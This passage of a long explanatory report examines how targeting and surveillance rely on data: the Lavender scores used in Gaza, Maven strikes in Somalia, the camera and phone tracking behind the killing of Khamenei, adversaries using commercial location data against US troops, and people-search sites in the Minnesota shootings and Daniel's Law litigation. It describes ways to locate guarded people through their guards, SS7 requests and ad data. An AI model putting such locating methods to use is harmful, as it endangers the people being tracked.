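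Small uncertainties at each step add up. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the marked person is a militant, a 90% chance that the phone is theirs and with them, and a 90% chance that they are still at home when the bomb lands. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The third chance depends on the delay between the alert and the strike. According to +972, bombs sometimes hit houses at night when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time.

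An alert about one phone also does not show who else is in the house. The military had another system for estimating how many civilians were in an area. Journalists who saw it in October 2023 described a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left and based on data from more than a million phones. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so many people could not charge their phones. A commander could therefore mistake an occupied block for an empty one.

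In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from this system in the source code of a public Israeli evacuation website, where the military had apparently left it by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The group could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it.

### What the laws of war require

No rule bans the use of scores or phone data in war, but the laws of war apply to an attack however it was planned. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must tell military targets from civilians and attack only military targets. They must also take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

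The military and its critics agree on much of this. The IDF states that members of an organised armed group and people who directly take part in fighting are lawful targets. Human Rights Watch accepts that an army may attack a commander at home if it meets all the other requirements. They mainly disagree about how much evidence an officer needs before treating someone as a member.

When there is doubt about a person's status, attackers must presume that the person is a civilian. A score of 80 out of 100 leaves doubt, and the law sets no threshold for resolving it. Human Rights Watch argues that tools like Lavender reverse the presumption, because they treat people as suspects on the basis of behaviour that may be lawful. Joining a chat group with a militant or changing phones does not amount to fighting or to membership of an armed group. The Unit 8200 lecture used the word "terrorist", which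 the laws of war do not define and which can cover people who are civilians under those laws.

A high score could still be a lawful reason for an analyst to look for evidence of a person's military role, such as orders they gave or weapons they carried. The military says its directives require roughly this kind of investigation. The legal problem arises if officers acted on the score after checking only for a male voice, as B. described. Human Rights Watch concludes that strikes that harmed civilians and were based on such recommendations without sufficient scrutiny would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes.

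One officer defended the short checks by saying that there is no time in war to establish the case against every target. Precautions have to be feasible, and an officer under fire can't spend an hour on research. But a man asleep at home usually poses no immediate threat, so there is often time to check. By the officers' account, time was short largely because the military had decided to pursue tens of thousands of junior members, whereas in earlier wars it had bombed only senior commanders at home.

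The claim that officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior target raises a separate problem. An army has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack, and a fixed allowance for a whole class of targets leaves out the advantage of the particular attack. The military denies making such assessments by category. If the claim is true, correctly identifying every target would not have made the strikes lawful.

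### Accuracy, volume and the evidence from Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can spare civilians because a program can compare far more information than an analyst and does not get tired or angry. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Israeli military also said in December 2023 that the Gospel helped to identify combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

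Human analysts make mistakes too. An error rate of 10% would be an improvement if analysts working alone were wrong 20% of the time, but nobody has published their error rate. The number of mistakes also depends on the number of targets, and Israeli officers have said that their tools produce as many targets in days as used to take a year. Analysts who choose 50 targets and get 20% wrong make ten mistakes, while a tool that produces 1,000 targets with a 10% error rate leads to 100. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting but judges that Israel's use of it in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

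The United States started using AI in targeting several years before the Gaza war. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision software to detect objects such as people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version of the study published by the American news outlet The Intercept. The deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from these figures.

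| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. The evidence for that higher toll is weak, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and a rise from there to one in five could easily be chance.

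The study can't show that Maven caused any of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar area with the new rules but without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it.

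For the same reasons, the study can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths. Looser rules could have raised the total even if the software made individual strikes more careful. The study shows only that civilian harm did not fall after Maven arrived, so Maven's supporters can't cite Somalia as evidence that it protects civilians. When asked about the findings, Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, said its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny reports no figures from the company to support this.

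The Somali results apply only loosely to Lavender, because Maven's early software detected objects in video, while Lavender scored people using records about them. The early software was also less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain, and at times less than 10%, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Later software is probably much better, so the study may not reflect what current systems can do.

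Even with better detection, attackers could misidentify what the software finds. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, one of the men inside, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the attackers were wrong about who was in it.

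### Selecting people and attacking them

Lavender produced a score and Where's Daddy produced an alert, but a person still had to order the strike, so neither system is an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. An example would be a drone that searched an area, classified someone as a soldier and fired without anyone's approval. A person also had to order the 2026 strike on Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, although the attackers already knew whom they wanted to find and didn't need a score to identify him.

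How much this difference matters depends on what the person does before approving a strike. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes an invented attack in which a program gives a man called Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. An analyst who can reject the score has three minutes to review Christo's social-media posts, contacts and movements, doesn't finish, and confirms it. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias, and a short deadline makes this more likely.

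According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge of further discussions, which aim to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The rules might not be legally binding. The UN definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, so rules based on it would leave out Maven, and presumably Lavender too. An army could avoid such rules by having an officer approve each name on a list, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on each one.

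## Traffic cameras and soldiers' phones in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli air strike in the opening wave killed Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader. Israel had reportedly studied his bodyguards for years through Tehran's traffic cameras. In April, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, told Congress it had received reports that adversaries were using commercial location data against its personnel.

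### The cameras near Pasteur Street

Khamenei's offices were in a compound near Pasteur Street in central Tehran. The fullest account of the camera operation is The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, which first appeared in the Financial Times and relies on unnamed sources. They said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and sent the pictures to servers in Israel. One camera was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Software then helped build a file on each guard and driver, with his address, hours of duty, route to work and the official he usually protected or drove.

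An intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation gave the Associated Press much the same account (Kang and Mednick, 2026, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*). Both described the view of the parked cars, but only the person briefed on the operation said that Israel had hacked almost all the cameras. The details match the earlier report so closely that some of the sources may be the same people.

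There is much stronger evidence that Tehran's cameras were insecure. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 of them and published gigabytes of footage and internal data. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of Iran's parliament, said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections.

### Finding a guarded person through the guards

A leader who carries no phone and travels in an official car leaves few records of his own. But his guards and drivers leave records when they commute, park and call their families, and their work requires them to be with him. Their records therefore reveal far more about where he is than those of ordinary friends, which usually give only a rough location.

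The movements of a guard or driver reveal more about an official's location if he is assigned to the official rather than to a building. Suppose an official is at his office on half of all mornings, and his personal driver's car is parked outside on 95% of those mornings and 10% of the others. Seeing the car raises the chance that the official is inside from 50% to about 90%. A guard assigned to the building comes to work whether or not the official is there, so seeing his car would leave the chance at 50%.

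Israel had reportedly used the same weakness eight months earlier, during its 12-day war with Iran. On 16 June 2025 Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker about 30 metres below a mountain slope in Tehran. The officials came in separate cars and without phones. Israeli jets bombed the entrances soon after the meeting began, killing some of the guards outside but nobody in the bunker. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, based on interviews with Iranian and Israeli officials, reports that Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards who waited outside. Guards had also posted on social media. An Israeli defence official said fear of assassination had led Iran to use more bodyguards, which gave Israel more people to track.

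By then Iran had extended its phone ban to the guards, but someone broke it. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a single lapse can defeat it. If each of 20 guards has a 5% chance of bringing a phone, and they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). Guards also go home, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) quotes an Israeli official as saying that a guard who can't use a phone at work will check it as soon as the shift ends.

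It is hard to credit any one source of data with a particular strike. Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, cited by Kang and Mednick, attribute the discovery of the June meeting to street cameras, not phones. Cameras and phones may both have contributed.

### The human source and the meeting that moved

Knowing a leader's routine is not enough to time a strike, especially if he changes his plans. On 28 February the attackers needed to know about one meeting, and most accounts say they learned of it from people as well as data.

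The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), originally a New York Times report, says that the CIA tracked Khamenei for months, learned that he would be at a meeting of senior officials at the compound on Saturday morning, and passed this to Israel. The two governments had planned to attack at night but changed the time. The report does not mention cameras. Israeli sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the meeting had moved from the evening to the morning. They also said there had been no single breakthrough, since Israel had monitored Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year.

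The Financial Times's sources called the cameras one of hundreds of intelligence streams. On the day of the meeting, hacked cameras and phone networks reportedly showed officials on their way there, but the Americans also had a human source, which two people described as more concrete. The CIA declined to comment. According to a commentary in Just Security, recruiting that source reportedly set off the operation, and the cameras supported it.

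Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm with high certainty that a target is at the location and who is with him. This is much stricter than the 20-second check reported for junior targets marked by Lavender in Gaza. Even so, the published accounts disagree about where in the compound Khamenei was. Some place him in his office, and others with his family on an above-ground floor of his residence or in a building near the meeting.

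Khamenei also made himself more vulnerable by staying above ground even though negotiations had stalled and American forces had gathered nearby. He had two bunkers that Israeli bombs could not have reached. Israel also reportedly disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street so that his guards' phones would seem busy to callers, which would have made it harder to warn him.

Intelligence about a planned meeting can be wrong. In early March Israel bombed a building in Qom when it expected dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, to be meeting there. They had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official later said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the members.

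### Central Command's written answer

On 14 April 2026, US Central Command answered four written questions from the office of Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon. It said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel, and had passed the reports to the staff who protect American forces. Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress from both parties published the answers on 28 May with a letter to the Pentagon.

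The answer does not name an adversary, give the number of reports or their dates, or state whether any attack followed. The word "or" also leaves unclear whether anyone did more than watch. The command did not explain whether the threat reports described confirmed operations or only suspicions. The lawmakers asked for more information and did not get it, and the Pentagon did not respond to press questions, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026).

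Wyden's press release, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), presents the matter as confirmed, which goes further than the command did. Many reports also name Iran, which is an inference, though a sensible one. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, considers Iran the most likely candidate because it was fighting the war, followed by China or Russia.

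### A warning from 2016

The lawmakers argued in their letter that the Pentagon had known of the danger for a decade. In 2016 a contractor showed senior officers of the Joint Special Operations Command how commercial data could reveal people's routines. The contractor followed phones from American bases used by special forces to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for those forces and their allies. In 2024 journalists repeated the exercise with a free sample from an American broker. The sample covered 11 million devices, and 12,313 of them appeared to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

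The letter asked the Pentagon to disable the advertising ID on its phones and to require the same of personal phones taken to bases or on deployment. It also asked the Pentagon to replace Google Chrome with browsers that block tracking, and to enrol personnel who are California residents in the state's system for deleting data held by brokers. Google replied that Chrome had "industry-leading security" and that it had long supported stronger rules on data brokers.

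Central Command's other answers show that its protections were only partial. Its personnel could use their own smartphones in the region. A December 2025 policy required them to switch off location features when they did not need them, and the strictest version of its rules took effect on the day the war began. But the command acknowledged that switching these features off does not always fully disable them.

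When asked whether the advertising ID was disabled on government phones, the command answered "Yes". It said it had turned off personalised advertising, but that users could still edit a setting called "Ad Targeting Information". The lawmakers took this to mean that the ID was still active. They may well have been right, but the command did not explain how the two settings relate.

The individual services gave firmer answers over the summer. Their memos accompany a second letter, from Wyden and Harrigan (2026). *US military turns off ad trackers on devices amid Middle East targeting* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds the Army's dates.

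| Service | Advertising ID on government phones | On Windows computers |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Off by default since at least February 2026 | Off since before 2021 |
| Air Force | Android: off since July 2026; Apple: off, no date | Off since July 2026 |
| Navy | Off, no date | Not mentioned |
| Special Operations Command | Off, no date | Off "recently", as of late July 2026 |

But data from American military sites was still on sale. In their letter of 4 September, Wyden and Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and former special forces officer, suggested three explanations. Some units might not have fully disabled the ID, or might have done so only recently. Brokers might be recognising phones by other details. Or all the data might come from the personal phones of troops and contractors, which the new settings do not cover.

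The lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to check whether location data the government had already bought included records from its own bases. This would be a good test because it would show what a buyer can see, rather than what a setting should prevent. The Pentagon said only that it would answer the lawmakers directly.

### Tracking attempts through phone networks

Even with its advertising ID disabled, a phone can be tracked through a weakness in mobile networks. When a phone roams abroad, its home operator needs to know which foreign network is serving it. Operators exchange this information through an old signalling system called SS7. Someone with legitimate operator access to SS7 can request a phone's rough location, and so track the phone without installing anything on it.

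The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes records of such requests, which come from the research project Mobile Surveillance Monitor. Networks in the Middle East blocked a wave of these requests shortly before the war and in its first days. Two security experts who reviewed the records thought they suggested a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab linked at least some of the requests to an Iranian phone operator and said they targeted specific devices.

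These records are good evidence that someone tried to locate particular phones, but weaker evidence of who did it, because Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* found that surveillance groups hide behind legitimate network connections that they lease or otherwise gain access to. Blocked requests also don't show whether other requests got through.

The same article contains the most specific claim about advertising data. An unnamed US official believed that people linked to Iran had used commercial databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan, and one of the article's sources said that Iran was suspected of identifying hotels with American staff and contractors in this way. The US had moved personnel into hotels in several countries for their safety. Advertising data would be particularly useful for finding these hotels, because satellite images can show where an airbase is but not which hotels have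 American guests.

Iran and its allies hit hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere in the Gulf, injuring some Americans, but phone data was only one possible clue to where Americans were staying. The Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain's capital, was listed in a public database of US government spending because it had contracts to house military personnel. Some personnel had left hotel reviews and Facebook posts, and Iran could also use human spotters. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2026), Iran had also used a reconnaissance satellite bought from China to target American bases.

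A US official told the Financial Times that any claim that tracking played "a significant role" in the attacks was "a departure from the facts". The official may have had reasons to play down a security failure, but no published case contradicts the denial. L'Orient Today's *Tehran allegedly tracked US phones in the Middle East* also notes that no specific case directly links the tracking to Iran's targeting of American troops.

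### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders had access to Tehran's cameras | Leaked footage, an Iranian lawmaker's warning, several unnamed officials | Strong |
| Israel used the cameras to learn guards' routines | Two news reports whose unnamed sources may overlap | Moderate |
| Cameras were decisive in killing Khamenei | Contradicted by accounts of a human source | Weak |
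| Central Command received reports about commercial location data | Its own written answer | Very strong |
| Iran used such data to find Americans | One unnamed US official, and inference | Weak to moderate |
| Someone tried to locate phones through mobile networks | Network records reviewed by two experts | Strong |
| Tracking led to a particular attack on Americans | No published case | Very weak |

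The result for Khamenei is certain, but almost everything known about the method comes from anonymous sources, who may prefer talking about cameras to exposing an informant. Public statements are too vague to establish the method. President Trump credited "highly sophisticated tracking systems", according to Fox News, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed an "information breach that likely still exists", according to Israel National News. A military command has confirmed in writing that it received the warnings about American soldiers' phones, but nobody outside the government knows what harm resulted.

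### How traffic control and advertising came to serve attackers

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and it uses subway cameras with face recognition to identify women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. The cameras showed most of the city to the state and to anyone who hacked them. Sanctions made hacking easier because they often left Iran relying on older equipment and pirated software. Iran had also routed its internet traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut people off during unrest. Officials' messages passed through those hubs too, and Israel could reportedly intercept them there.

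Access to thousands of cameras used to be of limited value because people had to watch the footage. Software can now search it for a particular person or vehicle almost immediately. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI system searched the data collected in Iran for clues to leaders' movements, but they released no evidence of how well it works.

An adversary can buy advertising data without breaking into any system, perhaps through a company that hides the real customer, and the broker may never learn what the buyer wanted it for. The Pentagon itself has bought location data that came from Muslim prayer and dating apps, among other sources. Sherman argues that governments have left gaps in privacy law partly for the sake of national security, and that these gaps now expose their own forces. Closing them would also deprive American agencies of a source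 of intelligence, which helps to explain why the 2016 warning led to so little.

Iran also took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute, a research centre south of Tel Aviv, just before a missile hit the building in June 2025, the head of Israel's cyber agency said, according to ASIS International. After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of a special surveillance system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times republished as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026).

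## The Minnesota shootings and private buyers of personal data

Private individuals can also find out where someone lives by using people-search sites, which are data brokers that serve the general public. In the United States, anyone can look up a name on these sites and see home addresses, phone numbers and relatives, sometimes for free. Some of this information comes from property records and other public documents. In June 2025, police found a list of 11 people-search sites in the car of a man who had attacked two state lawmakers at their homes.

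### The attacks of 14 June 2025

Vance Boelter went to the homes of four Minnesota lawmakers in one night, masked and dressed as a police officer, in an SUV made to look like a police vehicle. He killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state representative, and her husband Mark. He also shot state senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette, who both survived. Of the other two lawmakers, one was on holiday, and Boelter left the other's home when real police arrived.

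Boelter pleaded guilty to federal charges in June 2026 in an agreement that spared him a possible death sentence, according to JURIST's *Minnesota man pleads guilty, avoids federal death penalty*. He still faced state murder charges at the time. On 23 July a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, WTOP News reported in *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

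Notebooks in the SUV contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, according to an FBI affidavit described in The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker’s alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). Hortman's address was next to her name, along with her husband's first name. The list of people-search sites included notes on which were free and what information they required. JURIST reports that Boelter intended to kill 45 officials in several states, which goes further than the affidavit as The Record describes it, since the names alone don't show what he had decided to do.

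### Did people-search sites lead him to the houses?

Some people treated the list as proof that data brokers had enabled the murders. Jeff Jockisch, whose company sells digital protection to executives, called the evidence that Boelter used brokers "overwhelming". Senator Ron Wyden said Congress needed no more proof that people were being killed because of data on sale to anyone with a credit card.

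The affidavit states that Boelter's preparations included "identifying" websites for finding personal information, but a list of sites does not show which ones he used. Five days after the attacks, The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What are ‘people search’ websites* (2025) reported that it was still unclear whether he had got the addresses from these sites or by other means. His notes on prices suggest that he had at least looked at some of the sites. Records of his searches or payments would be much better evidence, but he pleaded guilty, so there was no federal trial at which prosecutors might have presented them.

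Boelter could also have found both lawmakers without a broker. Hortman's campaign website gave her home address, and Hoffman's was on his official legislative page. Boelter wrote in his notes that most American property records are public. Removing both lawmakers from every people-search site would therefore have left their addresses easy to find.

The sites could still have mattered for the other names. Some of those officials presumably did not publish their addresses, and looking up dozens of people in several states through local property records would take much longer than searching a few national databases. So brokers may have made a longer series of attacks easier to plan, but nobody has shown that they made these two attacks possible.

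### Cases with a clearer trail

An older case provides much better evidence. In 1999 a man who had been stalking Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old in New Hampshire, paid an online investigation company to find out where she worked, then shot her as she left. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that a company selling such information must take reasonable care not to put the person it concerns in danger.

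Atlas Data Privacy Corporation's *Complaint* (2024), filed in a New Jersey lawsuit, describes a police officer who had helped arrest a leader of a criminal organisation. Investigators found photographs of her home on the group's devices, including night-time pictures of her child's bedroom window. According to the complaint, the group had hired a private investigator who found her address on data broker websites. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the complaint cites seized devices and text messages as evidence linking the brokers to the surveillance, which the Minnesota notebook does not provide.

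In another case in the complaint, strangers posted links to broker pages showing the home address of two married police officers, Scott and Justyna Maloney, together with death threats. An online personality had filmed Justyna during a routine call and published an edited video. Weeks later, police arrested two armed men near the couple's house. Posting links like these also exposes people to strangers who would never have searched for them.

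### Priests identified through a dating app

Boyer's killer knew her name and wanted to find her, but location data can also be used to work out who someone is. In July 2021 the general secretary of the US bishops' conference resigned shortly before The Pillar, an American Catholic news site, reported that his phone had regularly sent signals from the gay dating app Grindr. The Pillar had identified him from commercial location data that did not contain his name.

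The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a Colorado non-profit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had spent at least $4 million on data from Grindr and other dating apps and had shared its findings with bishops. The group compared the movements of app users' devices with the locations of church residences, workplaces and seminaries. Priests are unusually easy to identify this way because many live in church-owned buildings.

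Nobody attacked the general secretary, but he lost his post and his private life became news. The group's president defended the project as a way to help the Church deal with clergy who broke their promises. This defense doesn't answer the objection that the group obtained intimate data about people who had never agreed to an investigation. To find a few priests, the group had to buy records about many other users of the apps.

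A signal from a dating app shows that the app was active on a phone, but not whom the owner met or what they did. An accusation based on it can be wrong even when the phone is matched to the right person. Someone wrongly suspected in a confidential report to a bishop might never learn of the report.

Removing a listing from a people-search site would not have protected these priests, because the data did not list them by name. Grindr had stopped sending locations to advertising networks by 2020, but buyers could still use the records they already had.

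### Daniel's Law

New Jersey's Daniel's Law gives some officials the right to have their home addresses withheld. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grievance against the federal judge Esther Salas found her address online and went to her home disguised as a delivery driver. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and badly wounded her husband. The state passed the law that November, and Congress passed one for federal judges in 2022.

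The New Jersey law covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police and other law enforcement officers, and child protection investigators. It also covers immediate family members who live with them. It does not cover state legislators, so Hortman and Hoffman could not have used it even if they had lived in New Jersey.

After a covered person asks a company in writing to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished home phone number, the company has ten business days to comply. "Disclosing" includes keeping the information in a searchable database, even if nobody searches for it. *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (Pierre-Louis, 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court's main opinion on the law, explains how lawmakers changed these rules.

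| | 2020 version | 2022 version | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request needed before suing for damages | No | Yes | Yes |
| State office must approve the request | No | Yes | No |
| Time to comply with a request | 72 hours | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Fault needed for basic damages | A reasonable person would have seen the danger | None | None |
| If the company breaks the law | Court may award damages | Court may award damages | Court must award damages |

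Basic damages are at least $1,000 per violation, even if the person can't prove a larger loss. A court can also order the company to stop and to pay legal costs, and it can add punitive damages if the company wilfully or recklessly disregarded the law. Deliberately or recklessly publishing an address in a way that puts someone at risk can also be a crime.

Covered people can transfer their claims to someone else, which has allowed many small claims to be combined into very large ones. About 19,700 people have transferred theirs to Atlas Data Privacy Corporation, which runs a service through which they can send requests. If a company ignored one request from each, it would owe at least $19.7 million. That gives brokers a strong reason to comply and makes the lawsuits attractive to investors. Atlas has millions of dollars in outside litigation finance, according to Krebs on Security (2024),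 a news site about computer crime.

By November 2025, Atlas and individual officers had 111 cases in New Jersey's state courts and 52 in federal court. Parikh (2025), a lawyer for Atlas, gave these figures in a letter asking the state to bring the state cases together. In 29 of the 111, the company being sued had failed to respond properly and faced a default judgment or already had one against it. Atlas had settled and dismissed eight others. Parikh also wrote that many companies had complied without a lawsuit.

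Daniel's Law also would not cover a parent who lives apart from the person it protects. Edwin Maldonado, a detective who worked against the MS-13 gang, moved his family to a remote place after death threats. The gang could not find him, so in 2009 its members tried to burn down his mother's building and set fire to the one next door by mistake.

### The suit against Babel Street

Most of Atlas's suits concern names and addresses, but in October 2024 it sued Babel Street, a Virginia company whose software maps the movements of phones by advertising ID, much as Webloc does. Atlas had hired a private investigator to find out whether companies were selling its users' data.

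A Babel Street salesperson told the investigator that the company served only governments and their contractors. The investigator replied that he was considering government work, and Atlas said he was told "that's good enough". He received a two-week trial and used it to find the homes and daily movements of several New Jersey police officers. One was Justyna Maloney, whose iPhone appeared nearly 100,000 times over several months. The only app on it that used her location belonged to a department store. The investigator could not conclusively find her husband's phone, but hers showed where they both lived.

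Atlas chose the examples and had a financial interest in the outcome, so the trial does not show how often such a search would succeed. But Atlas recorded the investigator's screen and showed the recordings to five news organisations, so it is unlikely to have invented the results. Babel Street did not respond to Krebs on Security's requests for comment.

The case tests whether a law about addresses can also restrict location data. A map of phone signals does not list anyone's address, although a cluster of night-time points on one house comes close to revealing it. Atlas says Babel Street also bundled people-search services with its software, which would make it easier to argue that the company disclosed addresses directly. Some states avoid this problem by banning the sale of precise location data.

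Babel Street tried to move its case to federal court. In March 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court which covers New Jersey, declined to reconsider a ruling that had sent dozens of Atlas's suits back to state court, as listed in Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corporation, et al v. Babel Street Inc* (2024).

### The constitutional challenge

Atlas can win these cases only if Daniel's Law is constitutional. The companies argue that publishing a true address is speech protected by the First Amendment. Every federal judge in New Jersey withdrew from the main group of cases, so a judge from Pennsylvania heard them. In 2024 he upheld the law after interpreting it to require negligence, meaning that a company would owe damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care. He thought the law would probably be unconstitutional otherwise.

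The companies appealed, and the Third Circuit asked New Jersey's supreme court whether the law requires any fault. The companies argued that it does not, because a law without a fault requirement would be easier to overturn. Atlas and the state argued that it does, even though this would make their own cases harder to win.

On 12 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that basic damages require no fault. Lawmakers had removed the "reasonable person" wording in 2022 but kept a fault requirement for punitive damages, so the court inferred that they had left it out of basic damages on purpose. A company that acted carefully but received too many requests to process in ten days could therefore still owe money. The court left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit.

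First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think the ruling will probably lead to the law's end. The Third Circuit has since refused to pause evidence collection while it considers the challenge, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

The companies gained another argument on 27 October, when the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version of the law. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the law let officials sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. The lower court had also objected that a company could be liable without knowing it was breaking the law (*West Virginia Judicial Data Shield Lost First Amendment Test*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

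The West Virginia decision does not bind the Third Circuit, and New Jersey's law differs in an important way because it requires a written request, so a company knows exactly which address to withhold. Holding a company liable for missing the deadline through no fault of its own is still a problem, but lawmakers could fix this by restoring a fault requirement. The Third Circuit has suggested that only parts of the law may be unconstitutional, so it could instead strike down only the basic damages.

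### Safety, public records and the press

Supporters argue that judges and police cannot do their jobs properly if they fear for their families. Krebs on Security cites figures showing that threats against federal judges more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. The privacy group EPIC points to similar trends in a summary of its brief to the Third Circuit. These figures show that the danger is growing, but they don't measure how much of it comes from people-search sites.

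The free-speech group FIRE objects that the law can forbid someone to publish an address that anyone can still read in public records. It is hard to justify punishing a website for repeating what a government office shows to every visitor. But a people-search site is more dangerous than local records because it combines records from the whole country and adds relatives and phone numbers. Someone using local records usually has to know where to look.

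Where an official lives can also be news, so the West Virginia law's lack of an exemption for news reporting is a real danger to journalism. RCFP's *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), from a group that defends press freedom, criticises the law for this omission. Patterson's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025) concerns a New Jersey journalist who learned that his city's police director lived about two hours away. The state's supreme court ruled against him, leaving him able to report the town but not the street address. That seems a reasonable compromise in his case, since the distance was the story, but it would work less well if a reporter needed to show that an official owned a particular house.

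### Protection for officials or for everyone

Limiting the law to officials is easier to defend because it responds narrowly to documented threats. But it protects people whose conduct the public has good reason to examine, and excludes many people in as much danger. Someone who has fled a violent partner may need to hide their address more urgently than most judges do, and the public has almost no reason to know it. Ana, the nurse from the earlier example, would have no rights under Daniel's Law if a former partner or patient threatened her.

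Unlike a stranger, a partner knows the person's relatives, friends, habits and date of birth, so they can recognise the right entry among people with the same name. A listing for a sister or parent may be enough to find someone who has no listing of their own.

Connecticut has passed a law that lets any consumer have an online profile of their personal information deleted. Several people-search companies have sued, according to Law360, arguing that the law singles out businesses that publish public material and punishes them harshly for speech. A law that covers everyone avoids favoring some occupations over others, but it restricts more speech, so a court may find it harder to uphold. Minnesota residents gained a right to request deletion on 31 July 2025, nearly seven weeks after the shootings.

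### How well removal works

In 2024 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested ways to remove people's listings from 13 people-search sites, using 32 volunteers. It signed up 28 of them for seven paid removal services and sent requests by hand for the other four. The 28 started with 332 listings, about 12 each, and after four months the services had removed 117 (35%). The two best services removed about two-thirds, and requests sent by hand removed 70%. With only four volunteers per method, small differences between the best results mean little.

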